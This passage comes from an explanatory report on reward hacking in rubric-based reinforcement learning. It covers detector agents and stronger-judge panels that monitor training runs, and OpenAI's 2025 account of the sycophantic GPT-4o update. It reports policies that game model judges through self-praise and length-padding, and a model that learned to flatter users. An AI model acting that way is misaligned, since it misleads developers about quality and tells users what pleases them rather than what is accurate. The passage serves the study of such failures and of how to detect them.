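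The damage was large in some settings. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Such damage might not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bonus.

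### How well the detector worked

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking in training records. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate quality and bias scores. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it became common.

The detector's estimates, in the last column of the table, were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the estimate still fell within the range of plausible dates. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps, missed three of the six cases. The detector cost about five cents per run.

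These results are promising, but they don't show that the detector would work as an alarm. It examined finished runs, so it could find the feature in late answers, where it was obvious, and then trace it back to earlier ones. All six runs it was tested on contained reward hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Testing it on the two runs without reward hacking would have been a natural way to check this.

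A version of the detector with a different language model dated the start of exploitation in the HealthBench self-praise run to within one step, but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. A developer who relied on that explanation would have fixed the wrong thing.

### Rechecking answers with stronger judges

Another way to monitor training is to have stronger judges recheck a sample of answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test prompts.

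Their exploitation rate looks only at criteria that the training judge has started to mark as met since the previous check. It is the share of these, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

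The rise is more informative than the starting level. An inconsistent judge will mark some criteria as newly met by mistake even if the policy hasn't changed, so part of the initial 39% may be noise. The panel can also share the training judge's errors, as Kohli's judges did, and those errors don't count towards the rate.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it could not show when to stop training. Each setting was run only once, so the timing could differ in another run.

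The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer calculates how probable those answers would be if the policy couldn't see the rubric. This probability should rise as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The developer can therefore use it to estimate when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the fault.

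A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In a sample of rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. As with the faulty HealthBench rubrics described earlier, a calibration set for those criteria couldn't reveal the problem.

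### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The way a developer combines several rewards can cause a similar failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

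OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal did not come from a model-based judge, so the episode is not an example of a judge's error. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

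An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives them 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main reward 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If only one of the new signals is added, the candid answer still scores higher, so either signal would pass a test on its own. When both are added, the flattering answer scores higher, although the main reward's scores haven't changed. A developer therefore has to audit the combined reward and repeat the audit whenever the reward weights change. One test, for instance, is to add flattery to otherwise identical answers and check whether the total rises. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, and the update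 also changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher data, so the cause may have been more complicated.

OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. But the A/B test partly measured whether users liked the answers, which the new signal also rewarded, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to please them. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

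Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. According to OpenAI, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

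Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. However, a policy could also learn to exploit the sycophancy score. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method in training and in these tests. If it did, the results could miss any flattery that the method fails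 to recognise.
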